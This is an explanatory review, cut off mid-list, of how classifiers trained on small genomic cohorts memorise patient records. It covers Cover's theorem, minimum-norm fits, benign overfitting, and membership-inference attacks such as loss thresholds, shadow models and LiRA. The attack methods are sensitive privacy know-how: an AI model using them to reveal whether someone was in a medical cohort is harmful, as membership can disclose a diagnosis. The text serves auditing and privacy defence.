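# Memorisation of training records by classifiers built on few samples and many genes

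## Small cohorts, many genes and what memorising a record means

A genomic classifier is a program that uses gene measurements to assign a person, a tumour or another organism to a category, such as a disease subtype. The measurements may be gene expression data, which show how active each gene was in a tissue sample, or genotype data, which show which version of the DNA sequence an individual carries at each of many positions, called variants. To build a classifier, researchers collect records whose categories (labels) they already know, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match those labels.

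A trained model can retain information about individual training records. In medicine, this information may reveal who took part in a study, and a model that relies on peculiarities of the patients in its training data may perform poorly on new patients. Genomic data are especially prone to both problems because they cover few patients but include very many measurements of each.

### The shape of the data

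Three numbers describe such a dataset: n, the number of training records (usually patients); p, the number of measured features (usually genes or variants); and S, the number of training records with a given label. Papers on image models call S the number of "shots".

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a research collection of about 10,000 samples from 33 types of human cancer. Feldner-Busztin, Firbas Nisantzis and colleagues (2023), in *Dealing with dimensionality*, found it in 73 of the 100 papers they surveyed on machine learning with several kinds of molecular data. Tucker, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Privacy of Synthetic Gene Expression Data*, describe its breast cancer cohort of 1,089 patients in five subtypes. The largest subtype, luminal A, has 562 patients and the smallest, normal-like, has 40, so S varies fourteenfold within one dataset. Sequencing a tumour's RNA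 measures over 20,000 genes, so before any are selected, p is about 18 times n, and about 500 times S for the normal-like subtype. Tucker and colleagues got their data from a privacy contest whose organisers had already cut the genes to a standard set of 978. With that set, p is just below n, but there are still about 24 genes for every normal-like patient.

A genotype matrix looks much the same. In *Differential Privacy Protection Against Membership Inference Attack on Machine Learning*, Chen, Wang and Shi worked with 28,820 variants for 4,390 individual yeasts. Each entry is 1 or 2, depending on whether that stretch of DNA came from a laboratory strain or a vineyard strain, and the label indicates whether the colony grew more than average with copper sulfate present. Using yeast avoided the complicated genetic background and ill-defined traits of humans, while the number of variants, p,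 remained far larger than the number of individuals, n.

Many datasets have more features per sample than these. The median in the survey by Feldner-Busztin and colleagues was 33,415 features against 447 samples. *Paired-Sample and Pathway-Anchored MLOps Framework for Robust Transcriptomic Machine Learning* covers one cohort of 42 people with 22,279 gene values each and another of 19 people with 20,502 each. As for S, most classes in existing molecular datasets have fewer than 100 observations, according to *A survey on multi-omics-based cancer diagnosis using machine learning*.

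Some diseases have few patients to recruit. The review *Neurofilament Light Chain (NfL) in Neurodegenerative Diseases* gives Huntington's disease and the inherited forms of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis as examples. Measuring each patient also takes money, time and a range of expertise that one research group seldom has. Studies then lose some of the records they collect. The pancreatic cancer study *The Molecular Twin artificial-intelligence platform integrates multi-omic data to predict outcomes* had 93 patient samples available and kept 74 patients. In a neuroblastoma dataset that Feldner-Busztin and colleagues describe, only 190 of 407 patients had both of the measurements the analysis needed. Merging cohorts would increase the sample size, but it depends on what the participants consented to, and Chen and colleagues report that worry about genetic privacy hinders wide sharing.

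No comparable limit applies to p, the number of features. Laboratories take new kinds of measurements from the same patients, and most of the surveyed papers combined three or more kinds. One team started with over 7 million features and reduced them to 65.

### Fitting the training data

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The simplest genomic classifier has one parameter, a weight, for each gene. It multiplies each gene's reading by that gene's weight, adds up the products and chooses a label based on the total. With 20,000 weights and 1,089 patients, this model is overparameterised, meaning it has more parameters than training records. Overparameterised models can often interpolate, that is, reproduce every training label without error. Feldman and Zhang (2020) note in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that standard training of neural networks typically reaches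 95–100% accuracy on the training data even when accuracy on new data is much lower.

The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's performance on its training records and on new ones. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, trained an image classifier with several precautions against overfitting, known as regularisation, and it still had a gap of 8 percentage points, with 92% accuracy on new images. Regularisation uses a penalty or a stopping rule to keep a model from fitting its training data as closely as it could. The Lasso, a common choice in genomics, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes the weights of most genes to zero.

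### Three things called memorisation

Researchers use "memorisation" for at least three different things, and a result about one may not be evidence about the others.

**Label memorisation** means fitting a label that the model could not have predicted from the rest of the data. Planting false labels is a clean way to produce it. *Reason to Rote* (2025) did this with models trained on addition problems, some of which had wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. Partway through training, the models gave correct answers even to the mislabelled problems (5485 in this example). By the end, they reproduced the wrong answers nearly perfectly and were also nearly perfect at solving new problems correctly. A model can therefore memorise false labels and still perform well on new cases. Theorems about when a classifier can fit any assignment of labels to patients concern label memorisation.

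**Memorisation of a record** is a causal matter: the model's output on a record changes because that record was in the training set. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) introduced the usual score, which for record i is

mem(i) = Pr[a model trained on all n records labels i correctly] − Pr[a model trained on the other n − 1 records labels i correctly].

The probabilities are taken over the randomness in training, such as the model's starting weights. If 98 of 100 models trained with a certain patient classify that patient correctly, but only 38 of 100 trained without that patient do, the score is 0.60. A typical luminal A patient, whom hundreds of others resemble, might score 0.02, although the model fits both patients' labels equally well. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) still uses this score and describes it as a record's influence on itself.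 The same comparison works for other outputs, such as the model's confidence. Leave-one-out measurements, membership attacks and trials of protective training methods all concern memorisation of a record.

Averaged over the n records, the score equals accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on left-out records, which is almost the same as the generalisation gap. But a gap of 8 points could mean that every patient scores 0.08, or that 8% of patients score 1 and the rest score 0, which are very different situations for those patients. Testing a published classifier on other patients can estimate only the average, and any other differences between the two groups also affect the result.

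**Stored information** is what the finished model contains about a record's features, whether or not anyone can extract it. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) proves that, for certain classification tasks, any nearly optimal model must hold on the order of n × p bits about its training records, much of it about features irrelevant to the task. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) measure stored information as the mutual information between the model and its training data, minus what the model has learned about the population as a whole. For the simple task of telling a Gaussian cluster of points from a background, they proved that the amount an accurate model must store falls roughly as p/S. They also point out that memorising a label does not in general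 require storing the data point. A yes-or-no label is a single bit, while an expression profile is thousands of numbers. These lower bounds are evidence about stored information, but do not show that an outsider can extract it.

The causal score can miss stored information altogether. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) computed the influence of training samples on one another in a small language model. Samples with near-duplicates had much lower scores, because the model could still learn from one copy when the other was removed, yet these samples were extractable or nearly extractable from the model. A patient who gave two samples of the same tumour could look safe for the same reason.

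### The membership game

Membership inference is deciding, from a model or its outputs, whether a given record was in the training set. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, set it out as a game, here between a trainer and a guesser:

1. The trainer draws n records at random from a population and trains a model on them.
2. The trainer flips a coin that the guesser cannot see.
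3. On heads the trainer picks a record from the training set; on tails, a record from the population.
4. The guesser receives that record and its true label, queries the model, and answers "member" or "non-member". The guesser also knows n and what the population looks like.

The training and comparison records come from the same population, so the guesser can do better than chance only by using the model. In a real attack, if the training patients came from one hospital and the comparison patients from another, a guesser may do better than chance by recognising the hospital.

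Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is enough to let someone guess with some success whether a record was in the training set. They also proved that overfitting is not necessary, because someone who tampers with the training algorithm can produce a model that has a small generalisation gap but still reveals membership exactly.

Guessers usually rely on the fact that models tend to be slightly more confident about records they trained on. Suppose a guesser sees ten members and ten non-members and notes the model's confidence in each one's true label. These scores are invented:

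| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Non-members | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The guesser calls everyone above 0.80 a member. Seven of the ten members are above 0.80, so the true positive rate (TPR) is 0.7. Four of the ten non-members are too, so the false positive rate (FPR) is 0.4. Membership advantage is the difference, 0.3, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 means every answer is correct. It also equals twice the share of correct answers, minus one. Here 13 of 20 answers are correct, and 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.3.

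The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, and it does not depend on a threshold. The member has the higher score in 71 of the table's 100 such pairs, so the AUC is 0.71, compared with 0.5 for chance.

If the line moves up to 0.96, three members and no non-members remain above it, so the advantage is again 0.3. But all three records the guesser now calls members are members, whereas at 0.80 four of the eleven were not. This is why Carlini and colleagues want researchers to report the TPR at a fixed, low FPR, such as 0.1%. They compare a hypothetical Attack A, which identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, with an Attack B that is right 50.05% of the time about any user. The two have the same average accuracy, but B is practically useless. A simple attack on their own image classifier had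 the same weakness as B. It was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members.

Outside the game, most people are not members. If a guesser with a true positive rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 1% screens 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are members, it will flag 300 members and 990 non-members.

Low false positive rates are hard to measure in small cohorts. With ten non-members the FPR moves in steps of 10%, and with forty held-out patients in steps of 2.5%, so an auditor who wants the TPR at an FPR of 1% has to find more patients or pool results over many models. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) pooled results over 200 models trained on random subsets of the patients and calculated a separate AUC for each record. This AUC is the probability that a model trained on the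 record is more confident about it than a model that was not. In seven medical datasets, none of them genomic, they found some patients with values close to 1 while the AUC over all records stayed near chance. An AUC can therefore be badly misleading if it isn't labelled as per-record or overall.

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much one record can change the output of a training procedure. For any two datasets that differ in one record, and any set of possible models, the probability that training on one dataset produces a model in that set is at most e^ε times the probability for the other dataset, plus δ. The smaller ε and δ are, the less anyone can learn from the model about whether a particular patient took part, whatever method they use.

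### When membership is sensitive

The harm in a correct guess about membership depends mostly on who could have been in the cohort. Every patient in the TCGA breast cancer set had breast cancer, so anyone who learns that a woman's record is in it learns her diagnosis. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether cancer immunotherapy will work. Membership of its training set reveals that a person has cancer, even though the blood tests are ordinary. Membership of a training set drawn from the general population may reveal almost nothing. Membership is harmless for yeast, so the yeast matrix is a fair test of whether an attack works but not of how much it would harm anyone. In a study that compares patients with healthy volunteers, participation alone reveals little, but a person's group can reveal the illness.

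Geneticists faced this problem with pooled data before they worried about classifiers. In 2008 Homer and colleagues showed that pooled frequencies of genetic variants were enough to tell whether an individual had been in a study cohort. According to Tucker and colleagues, this result reshaped data-sharing policy at the US National Institutes of Health.

The guesser in the game already has the person's record, and correctly placing that person in the cohort reveals that they have the trait its members share. The need to have the record first protects some kinds of data better than others. An expression profile describes one tissue sample at one moment, and few outsiders will have a copy. A genotype barely changes over a lifetime, so someone who obtained it years ago for another purpose, for instance from a genealogy service, could still use it against a model trained today.

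## Why a model with more genes than patients can fit any labels

A linear classifier has one weight per gene. If there are at least as many genes as patients, some choice of weights will almost always reproduce the training labels, even if those labels are random. This can be proved by counting, without any assumptions about biology.

### Counting the labellings

With two categories, n patients can receive labels in 2^n different ways, which for 40 patients is about 1.1 trillion. A linear classifier reproduces one of these labellings if a flat boundary in the p-dimensional space of gene readings has all the patients of one category on one side and everyone else on the other. In 1965 the engineer Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings a boundary through the origin can separate:

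C(n, p) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose p−1)]

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one patient at a time. Suppose some boundary separates a given labelling of the first n patients. If a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new patient's point, shifting it slightly puts that patient on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so C(n, p−1) labellings extend in two ways, and C(n+1, p) = C(n, p) + C(n, p−1). A single patient can go on either side, so C(1, p) = 2, and repeating the step from there gives the sum.

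When n is at most p, the sum includes every way of choosing from n−1 items. These total 2^(n−1), so C(n, p) = 2^n and a boundary exists for every labelling. With fewer genes than patients the share drops, but not at once. For 40 patients it is:

| Genes in the model | Labellings a boundary can separate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 30 | 99.95% |
| 40 or more | 100% |

Perfect training accuracy with a 30-gene panel and 40 patients is therefore no evidence that the genes are related to the disease. This gene count assumes that researchers chose the panel without looking at the labels. If they searched 20,000 genes for those that best matched the labels, a much smaller panel could be enough to fit them perfectly.

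Cover's formula requires the records to be in general position, meaning that any p or fewer of them are linearly independent. When n is at most p, this means that no patient's profile is a weighted sum of the others' profiles. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) calls this a rather weak condition. Genotypes take only a few values, so one profile could be a weighted sum of others by chance, but Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, found the probability negligible for independent two-valued features when p is large enough. A duplicated profile does violate the condition, and if the two copies have different labels, no boundary can separate them.

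### The minimum-norm fit

Cover's count shows that suitable weights exist, and linear regression gives a formula for finding them. Let X be the table of training data, with one row per patient and one column per gene, and let y be the column of labels, coded +1 and −1. An exact fit is a list of weights w for which Xw = y. When p is larger than n, infinitely many such lists exist, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights.

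To find it, split w into a weighted sum of the training records, Xᵀa, and a remainder at right angles to all of them. The remainder has no effect on the training outputs and only makes w longer, so the shortest w has no remainder. What is left to solve is XXᵀa = y. Writing K for XXᵀ gives a = K⁻¹y, and therefore

w = XᵀK⁻¹y.

K has only n rows and n columns. Its entry for patients i and j is the sum, over all genes, of one patient's reading times the other's, so it measures how similar their profiles are. K has an inverse whenever the patients' records are linearly independent. The training outputs then equal the labels exactly, because Xw = KK⁻¹y = y. The weights w are a sum of the patients' profiles, each multiplied by its coefficient in a.

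In an example with two patients and three genes, the first patient has readings (2, 0, 1) and label +1, and the second has readings (1, 2, 0) and label −1. Each profile has an inner product of 5 with itself and 2 with the other. The coefficients are +1/3 and −1/3, so w is a third of the difference between the profiles, (1/3, −2/3, 1/3). The first patient's output is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 and the second's is 1/3 − 4/3 = −1.

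A researcher can arrive at the minimum-norm fit without intending to. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) show in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, converges to this fit if it minimises squared error, starts from zero weights and takes small enough steps. Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared weights, approaches the same fit as the penalty shrinks to zero.

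### Leaving one patient out

Suppose the researcher removes patient i and fits the other n−1 exactly. The new model's output for patient i, written f₋ᵢ(xᵢ), will usually differ from that patient's label. The error follows from the original fit, with no retraining:

yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) = [K⁻¹y]ᵢ / [K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

Hastie and colleagues use the squares of these errors as a shortcut for cross-validation. The formula comes from inverting K in blocks, with patient i in one block and everyone else in the other. If d is the distance from patient i's profile to the closest weighted sum of the other profiles, then [K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ equals 1/d², and [K⁻¹y]ᵢ equals the left-out error divided by d². Dividing the second quantity by the first cancels d² and gives the left-out error.

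The quantity [K⁻¹y]ᵢ is also patient i's coefficient in the weights. Training therefore adds a copy of each patient's profile to the weights, in proportion to how wrong the model would be without that patient. In the toy example, the first patient's error is (1/3) ÷ (5/21) = 1.4. This matches the error of a model trained only on the second patient, which predicts −0.4 for the first patient instead of +1.

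With patient i in the training set, the output is yᵢ, so the formula gives the memorisation of the record in the causal sense, applied to the numerical output. It needs no assumption about how gene readings are distributed, so an auditor with the training data can compute it for every patient in a real cohort.

### Forty patients and 20,000 independent features

Now take n = 40, p = 20,000 and labels set by coin tosses. Assume that the features are independent and standardised to mean 0 and variance 1. A patient's inner product with their own profile is about 20,000, while the inner product of two different patients averages 0 and is typically within about 141 of 0. K is close to 20,000 times the identity matrix, so each patient's coefficient is close to their label divided by 20,000.

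When the model processes a training patient, the copy of that patient's profile contributes about 20,000/20,000 = 1 in the direction of the label. The other 39 profiles together contribute only about 0.04 in a random direction, and the exact coefficients compensate for this, so all 40 outputs are exactly +1 or −1.

The weights contain no copy of a new patient, so the output for that patient is a sum of 40 small chance similarities. It centres on 0 with a standard deviation of about √(n/p) = √0.002 = 0.045, which agrees with Hastie and colleagues' limit for the norm of the weights. Accuracy is 100% on the training patients and 50% on new ones. Removing one patient and retraining moves that patient's output from 1 or −1 to near 0, a shift of about 22 standard deviations. Adding more independent features would widen the gap, because outputs for new patients would shrink further while training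 outputs stayed the same.

### Data piling and support vectors

Projected onto the direction w, the 40 training patients fall on two points, one for each label. Statisticians call this data piling. *Double Data Piling for Heterogeneous Covariance Models* (Kim, Ahn and Jung, 2022) credits Ahn and Marron (2010) with the observation and notes that such a direction exists for any data with p larger than n. In the coin-toss example, the two piles are about 45 units apart along w, while new patients scatter around the midpoint with a standard deviation of 1.

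Piling can be a symptom of overfitting. *Flexible High-dimensional Classification Machines and Their Asymptotic Properties* (Qiao and Zhang, 2013) examines it in the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training records. The SVM does not reward distance from the boundary beyond a set amount, so many records pile up at that distance. A small measurement error in one of them can then change the direction of the whole boundary. Over ten simulated datasets, the direction of the SVM boundary varied about 15 times as much as that of a method that always rewards greater distance. These datasets had 12 variables and 240 records, so this kind of instability does not require more variables than records.

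Piling does not always mean poor predictions. Kim and colleagues proved that new records can also pile up, and be classified perfectly, as p grows and n stays fixed. Their proof assumes that nearly all features help to tell the classes apart. A disease that alters a few hundred genes out of 20,000 fits this assumption poorly. If a few directions of variation dominate the data, new records spread out along lines, and the direction that piles the training records no longer guarantees perfect classification.

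An SVM's support vectors are the records that determine its boundary. They are few when there are many records and few features. For Gaussian data, Hsu and colleagues cite an earlier result that implies about ten support vectors for 1,000 records with ten features. In high dimensions the proportion rises until every record is a support vector, which they call support vector proliferation. They proved that this happens exactly when each patient's coefficient in the minimum-norm fit has the same sign as that patient's label, and that the SVM is then identical to the minimum-norm fit. By the leave-one-out formula, the signs agree when no left-out patient's output overshoots that patient's label. In the coin-toss example, an overshoot would be a 22-standard-deviation event.

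Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, found a sharp transition near p = 2n ln n for independent Gaussian features, where p is the number of features and n the number of patients. That is about 295 features for 40 patients and about 15,200 for the 1,089 patients of the TCGA breast cancer cohort. They hypothesise that an SVM that penalises the absolute values of its weights, as the Lasso does, reaches the transition only at far higher dimensions.

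Support vector proliferation can expose patient records in some SVMs. A linear SVM can be stored as a single set of gene weights, without the patient records. A kernel machine, which uses a different measure of similarity to draw curved boundaries, generally has to keep the profile of every support vector, because its output for a new patient is a weighted sum of that patient's similarities to the training patients (*For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution minimizes*, 2020). If every patient is a support vector, the model file contains the whole cohort's gene readings. Anyone who receives the file can read them, though someone who can only query the model does not have that access.

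### Correlated genes

Real genes are not independent. Many rise and fall together because the same biological process controls them, or because a tissue sample contains more of one cell type. The effective number of features accounts for this. If C is the covariance matrix of the features, it is

(trace C)² / trace(C²),

where the trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. For standardised genes this equals p / (1 + (p−1)q), where q is the average squared correlation between two genes. If 20,000 genes are independent, the effective number is 20,000. If they form 200 unrelated groups of 100 genes that move in perfect step, it is 200. Even weak correlation matters a great deal. With q = 0.01, which corresponds to a typical correlation of only 0.1, the effective number is about 100, and adding more genes with the same average correlation will never raise it above 100.

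Hsu and colleagues illustrate how the effective number of features can matter more than the raw count. They fitted 32 data points using 32,769 features, varying how evenly the variation was spread between two versions. When the effective number was 108, all 32 points were support vectors and the SVM coincided with the minimum-norm fit. When it was 3.2, only 18 were support vectors and the two fits visibly differed.

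A model can usually fit any labels exactly even when genes are correlated. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extended Cover's count to data with fewer underlying dimensions than measured features. The count depends on how many dimensions the records span. If the profiles of 40 patients lay exactly in a 15-dimensional subspace, and were otherwise in general position within it, a boundary could separate only about 5% of the labellings. But measurement noise that differs from gene to gene moves the profiles off any such subspace. Real profiles therefore tend to remain linearly independent, so a model can still fit every labelling.

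Correlation between genes does change the outputs for new patients. With the 200 groups of genes, a model trained on coin-toss labels still outputs exactly +1 or −1 for each training patient, but its outputs for new patients have a standard deviation of about 0.5, compared with 0.045 when the genes are independent. The outputs for training and new patients still differ, but much less than the independent-feature calculation suggests.

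Estimates of the effective number from a small cohort can be too low. A covariance matrix calculated from 40 patients has variance in at most 39 directions, so putting it directly into the formula gives an effective number of at most 39, even if the true value is higher.

### When an exact fit still predicts well

Textbooks long treated an exact fit to noisy data as a sure sign of poor prediction. Hastie and colleagues calculated the error of the minimum-norm fit as p/n changes. The figures below come from their formula for independent features in the limit of large datasets, with a signal variance five times the noise variance. Errors are squared errors in predicting the signal, in units of the noise variance, so a model that always predicted 0 would have an error of 5.

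| p/n | Error on new records |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 |
| 1.1 | 10.5 |
| 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.6 |
| 500 | 4.99 |

The error rises sharply as p approaches n and then falls again, a pattern that Belkin and colleagues named double descent in 2018. At p = n, only one set of weights fits the data exactly, and those weights must be very large to match the noise. With more features, many sets of weights fit exactly, and the one with the smallest norm spreads the same correction over more features. Large models still predict poorly in this setting, despite the second descent. The best score in the table is at p/n = 0.5, and at 500, the ratio in the coin-toss example, the model is barely better than predicting 0 every time. Ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty beats the exact fit throughout.

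If a few hidden factors drive all the features, however, each extra gene is another noisy reading of the same factors, and Hastie and colleagues found that the error could keep falling as p grew. With many more features than records, the best ridge penalty was close to zero. The noise in the individual genes affects K much as a ridge penalty would, because it adds a roughly constant amount to the diagonal.

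Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when an exact fit to noisy labels comes close to the best possible accuracy, which they call benign overfitting. List the independent directions of variation in the data from strongest to weakest, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on. After setting aside the k strongest, define

rₖ = (sum of the remaining variances) / (largest remaining variance)

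Rₖ = (sum of the remaining variances)² / (sum of their squares).

R₀ is the effective number of features. Let k be the smallest number of directions we must set aside for rₖ to exceed a constant times n. Then, up to constant factors, label noise adds k/n + n/Rₖ times the noise variance to the error. Both terms must be small for overfitting to be benign, so there must be few strong directions compared with n, and the effective number of weak directions must be far larger than n. Benign overfitting also requires r₀ to be small compared with n, or the fit will lose the signal. Independent features fail this last condition because, with 20,000 of them and 40 patients, r₀ is 500 times n.

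Suppose instead that two equally strong hidden factors account for half the variance of 20,000 standardised genes, and noise specific to each gene accounts for the other half. The two strong directions have a variance of 5,000 each, and the other 19,998 have about 0.5 each. The effective number of features is only 8. But r₀ is 4, k is 2 and Rₖ is 19,998, so with 40 patients the label noise adds roughly 5% of its variance (2/40 + 40/19,998) to the error. A low effective number over all directions therefore doesn't rule out benign overfitting, because the condition concerns the weak directions left after the strong ones are set aside.

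This model still memorises its training patients. If its labels were random, it would output exactly +1 or −1 for every training patient, while its outputs for new patients would have a standard deviation of about 0.22. Tan, LeJeune and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* that many weak features unrelated to the label can absorb label noise. The absorbed noise hardly affects predictions for new patients, whose patterns in those features differ from the training patients' patterns contained in the weights. Overfitting can therefore be benign for accuracy without protecting the training patients' privacy.

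### Whether expression data meet the conditions

The argument that overfitting is benign in expression data depends on measurement noise. Bartlett and colleagues proved that overfitting is benign even when the data's variances fall off very quickly, provided that a small, equal amount of noise is added in every direction, p is much larger than n, and the total added noise is small compared with n but not exponentially small. Expression data somewhat resemble this, with a few biological processes plus noise in 20,000 gene readings, although the real noise is neither equal nor independent across genes.

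Variances may instead fall off steadily without levelling out. If the k-th variance is proportional to 1/k², for example, Bartlett and colleagues' results rule out benign overfitting. Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Error Rates for Kernel Classification under Source and Capacity Conditions*, found that with this kind of spectrum, an SVM with almost no regularisation keeps improving as records are added. For a 1/k² spectrum and a smooth enough rule, quadrupling the number of records halves the error. The two results are compatible because Cui and colleagues' main setting has no label noise, while Bartlett and colleagues assume that some is always present. Label noise is the more realistic assumption for a label such as survival after five years, which depends on much besides gene expression. The noiseless setting may be closer for a label such as the patient's sex.

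*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that whether an exact fit is benign can also depend on whether the features are Gaussian. This is true even for the well-studied fit that minimises the sum of the absolute weights, which is the limit of the Lasso as its penalty shrinks to zero. Expression counts are skewed and genotypes take only a few values, so results for Gaussian features may not carry over to them.

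It is not yet known whether expression data satisfy the conditions, and small cohorts are not enough to find out. The answer depends on the variance in the weak directions, but a cohort of 40 patients shows variance in at most 39 directions. Pooling all of TCGA would reveal more, but differences between its 33 cancer types would then dominate the strongest directions and change the spectrum. Even if the data do satisfy the conditions, the result would apply only to new patients from the same population, and would not cover most of the ways published classifiers fail at other hospitals.

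### From these proofs to trained models

Cover's theorem concerns whether weights that fit the labels exist, but training may never reach them. Many genomic classifiers use regularisation, which may prevent them from fitting every label. Tan and colleagues proved a version of the leave-one-out relation for logistic regression with a ridge penalty, in the limit of large n and p. In this version, a patient's output after training is the output they would have received if left out, shifted towards their label but not necessarily all the way. In simulations with about 500 training records, the predicted outputs closely matched the observed ones.

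Leading neural networks can also fit completely random labels exactly, as Zhang and colleagues showed in a 2016 experiment that Hastie and colleagues describe. But the linear formulas describe a network only when training barely changes its starting weights, so networks that learn their own features may behave differently.

Even when a model fits every label exactly, exposure differs between patients and depends on what the model reports. Suppose two patients with label +1 both receive an output of exactly 1, but would have received 0.95 and −0.4 if left out of the training set. If the model reports only a category, leaving out the first patient doesn't change that patient's result, but leaving out the second changes theirs from +1 to −1.

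## How memorisation of a single record is measured

An auditor who holds the training data can measure memorisation directly by retraining the model without a record. An outsider has only the finished model and must infer the record's effect from the model's outputs. Methods for inferring this effect range from comparing two averages to training hundreds of extra models. They differ mostly in how well they separate the effect of a record being in the training data from differences in how easy patients are to classify.

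### The gap between training and test performance

Measuring the generalisation gap requires one trained model and some patients whom the developers kept out of training. The gap is an average over patients, so it can't show which patients are exposed. It also doesn't reliably rank models by their vulnerability to attack. Carlini and colleagues trained many classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. Some had identical gaps, yet one of these was 100 times as vulnerable as another.

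The gap in loss between training records and new ones is more informative than the gap in accuracy. The loss on a record is −log p, where p is the model's confidence in the true label. It keeps falling as confidence rises from 90% to 99.9%, while accuracy stays the same. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) compares CIFAR-10 classifiers trained in the ordinary way with others trained with stronger regularisation. The ordinary models had an accuracy gap of 6 percentage points, but their average loss was 71 times as high on new images as on training images. Stronger regularisation narrowed the accuracy gap only to 5 points, but it cut the loss ratio to 1.9. The share of members that a strong attack detected at an FPR of 0.1% fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. The loss ratio is therefore a useful early warning that can be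 computed without running an attack.

### Retraining without the record

The memorisation score compares how often models label a record correctly when they trained on it and when they did not. Measuring it one record at a time is expensive. Feldman and Zhang calculate that a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of n/σ² training runs, which means millions of runs for 50,000 images and σ = 0.1. Their solution uses every model for every record:

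1. Draw t random subsets of the data, each containing m of the n records.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. For each record, take the share of correct answers among models trained with it and subtract the share among models trained without it.

The expected squared error of this estimate is at most

1/(pt) + 1/((1−p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2,

where p is the smaller of m/n and 1 − m/n. The number of models needed therefore doesn't grow with the number of records. Feldman and Zhang used subsets of 70%. With the 2,000 models they trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs, the formula gives a typical error of at most 0.05. About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a score of 0.3 or more.

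A shortcut, training the full network once and then retraining only its last layer on each subset, failed completely to detect memorised images. An auditor of a genomic classifier should repeat the whole procedure, including gene selection, for every subset. If the genes were chosen using all the patients' labels, a model trained without a patient's record still contains information from that patient.

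Exact leave-one-out retraining is practical for small cohorts, and the minimum-norm fit has a closed formula that makes retraining unnecessary. However, many linear classifiers have no randomness in training, so the score for a patient can only be −1, 0 or 1. The change in confidence or loss is then more informative. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) trained 100 models on random 80% subsets and measured how much including a record reduced its loss. The scores for a rare group of images averaged 2.4 and reached 80, so they are not comparable with scores on the accuracy scale, which never exceed 1.

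### One threshold for everyone

The loss threshold attack requires only the patient's record, the true label and the model's confidence in that label, whereas retraining without a record requires the training set. The attacker classifies the patient as a member of the training set if the loss is below a threshold, such as the average training loss. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025) reports that this kind of attack had an AUC of 0.60 on a CIFAR-10 network with 770,000 parameters and 0.64 on one with 11 million.

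In Carlini and colleagues' test, the loss threshold was no better than guessing at any FPR below 20%, a weakness that these averages do not show. The 1% of images with the highest losses were all non-members. A high loss is good evidence that a record was not in the training set, but a low loss is weak evidence that it was, because a typical record has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr note in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) that setting a separate threshold for each record greatly improves the attack.

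### A classifier trained on other models' outputs

In 2017 Shokri and colleagues introduced reference models, which they called shadow models. The attacker collects data from the same population as the target model's training set and trains several models that resemble the target. Because the attacker knows which records each of these models was trained on, they can train another classifier to predict, from a model's outputs and a record's label, whether the record was in that model's training set. The attacker then applies this classifier to the target model.

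This attack needs much more than the loss threshold does: similar data, a fair idea of how the developers trained the target, and enough computing power to imitate it. When Carlini and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, it detected only 0.3% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 0.0% for the loss threshold. It can learn that some categories are harder than others, but still applies the same rule to every record in a category.

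### LiRA

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) uses reference models to work out what to expect for one particular record:

1. Train reference models on random subsets, so that half include the record and half do not.
2. Convert each model's confidence p in the true label to φ = log(p/(1−p)). Confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, while φ is roughly normally distributed.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from models trained with the record, with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in. Fit another to the values from models trained without it, with μ_out and σ_out.
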